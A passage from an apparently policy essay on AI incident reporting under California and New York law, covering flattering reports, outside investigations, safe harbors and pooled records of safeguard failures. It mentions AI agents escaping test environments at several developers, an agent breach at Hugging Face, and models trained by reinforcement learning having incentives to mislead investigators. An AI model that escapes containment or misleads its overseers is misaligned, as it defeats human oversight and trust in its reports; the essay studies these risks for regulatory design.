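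### Flattering reports and independent checks

Developers have reasons to report successes more eagerly than failures. Both state laws already prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter companies from fabricating reports, but it is less useful against a company that submits 50 accurate accounts of attacks it stopped and never searches for the ones it missed.

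Outside investigators can help if the scope of their investigation is broad enough. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave access to two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were or how well the company had responded. The public still learned a lot about the agents' behavior from their report, but not which safeguards had worked.

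OpenAI could set those limits because it had invited the investigators voluntarily. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, which is a much weaker rule. Under GovAI's third recommendation, serious cases would require an independent investigation, and a regulator should make sure it covers the safeguards. For routine counts, it would be enough for auditors to draw their own samples, which makes the figures harder to manipulate.

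Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If they are right, an agent's own explanation of why it stopped is poor evidence that a safeguard worked. Investigators should instead rely on logs the agent could not change.

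### Legal exposure

Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, because it shows what a company knew and when.

Even a report of a successful defense often contains an admission. If a filter catches ransomware after the model failed to refuse to write it, the record shows that the company knew its model's refusals could fail. If another user later gets past both the refusals and the filter, the victim's lawyers will want to know what the company did about the first case, and a more candid report will give them more evidence.

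Current AI laws offer only partial protection. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, but other officials can still receive them. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers under the same law, the RAISE Act. Matias and Zhang argue that the act gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with this problem by having pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes details that identify the reporter before adding a report to its database. The FAA, which funds the system, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation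 was not deliberate and the pilot has had no recent violations.

Pilots have filed well over a million reports since 1976, so they evidently trust the arrangement. It may work less well for AI companies, because an expert could probably guess which of a handful of frontier developers had reported a particular event, whereas thousands of pilots could have strayed into a given piece of airspace. A company also has shareholders and lawyers who may object to a report that an individual employee would willingly send, so an AI version should accept reports from employees as well as companies.

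CIRCIA is a closer model for companies. It generally bars governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to take enforcement action against that company, and it keeps the report itself out of court. The underlying logs can still be used as evidence. This is sensible because it gives companies some protection for reporting honestly but doesn't let them hide a failure by reporting it.

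IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes safe harbors, and it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. This might keep companies in a voluntary scheme, but somebody would have to define good faith, and a deposit that a young company could afford would matter little to OpenAI.

A safe harbor could also protect a company that keeps reporting the same weakness without fixing it, so the protection should end if the company misses a deadline for the fix. GovAI is right to suggest a pilot, since nobody knows how much protection AI companies need before they will report candidly.

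### Details that help attackers

A full safeguard record could help an attacker. If it includes the margin by which a filter blocked an answer, the attacker learns which attempts came close to succeeding. Even a list of the active safeguards would show the attacker where to focus.

Accepting reports confidentially, as California's portal already does, reduces this risk. But a government database describing the weak points of every frontier model would be an attractive target. Regulators do not need to hold the most dangerous material, because a developer could keep the prompts and exact thresholds on its own systems and let an inspector examine them there.

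Both states will publish yearly reports that combine incidents and leave out names. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow a year later. These reports should be safe to publish, but they may not be very informative. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the California Assembly, told the August hearing that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Few or no incidents in the first report would not be a sign that safeguards are working, because even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

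A regulator could publish more without revealing much sensitive detail. It could release failure rates for each broad type of safeguard and threat after a delay of perhaps six months, and withhold any figure based on fewer than three developers. It should describe a specific weakness only after repairs are in place. The delay would also slow outside scrutiny, however. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach within days because the basic facts were public.

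Other developers need some information sooner than the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much the companies use it. The agreement's three categories do not include successful defenses, although a company that finds an effective way to stop a new attack could help the others by sharing it.

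### What pooled records could show

A developer sees only the threats that reach its own systems, so it can't tell whether somebody it banned gave up or moved to a competitor. A regulator with records from both companies might be able to match the two attempts. It could also notice that one trick had gotten past several companies' filters in the same week, which would suggest a shared weakness.

Pooling would be especially useful for events that are rare at any one company. Suppose that ten developers each run 500 risky tests of AI agents in a year. Five of them use one design of test environment and five use another:

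| | Tests | Escapes | Escapes per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, five developers | 2,500 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Design B, five developers | 2,500 | 10 | 4 |

A typical developer using design B would see two escapes in 500 tests and could attribute them to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the combined figures, since two equally safe designs would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The regulator could make the comparison only because developers had also reported the tests in which nothing escaped. It would still have to check whether the developers using design B had more capable models or ran more dangerous tests.

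A common record of contained and uncontained tests would have been useful in 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and each company had been learning mainly from its own cases. A regulator with that record could have started comparing the companies' test environments instead of only counting the breakouts.

Pooling also reduces uncertainty about safeguards that rarely face a threat. If a developer's last safeguard stops all 30 attacks it faces, its failure rate could still be as high as 10%. If ten developers with similar safeguards each get the same result, the upper bound on the group's failure rate falls to about 1%.

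However, the average can hide a weak company. Suppose ten developers each face 30 attacks. If nine stop every attack and the tenth misses three, the pooled failure rate is 1%, but the tenth developer's is 10%. The regulator should keep the companies' figures separate and tell each one privately how it compares with the rest, because the tenth developer might otherwise not know that three failures were unusual.

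Regulators would have to share records with each other to do much of this. California can send incident reports to the federal government and its own state agencies, and New York can send them to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The AI Act also allows the EU to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. These channels would be of little use for studying safeguards until the reports contain comparable information about safeguards.
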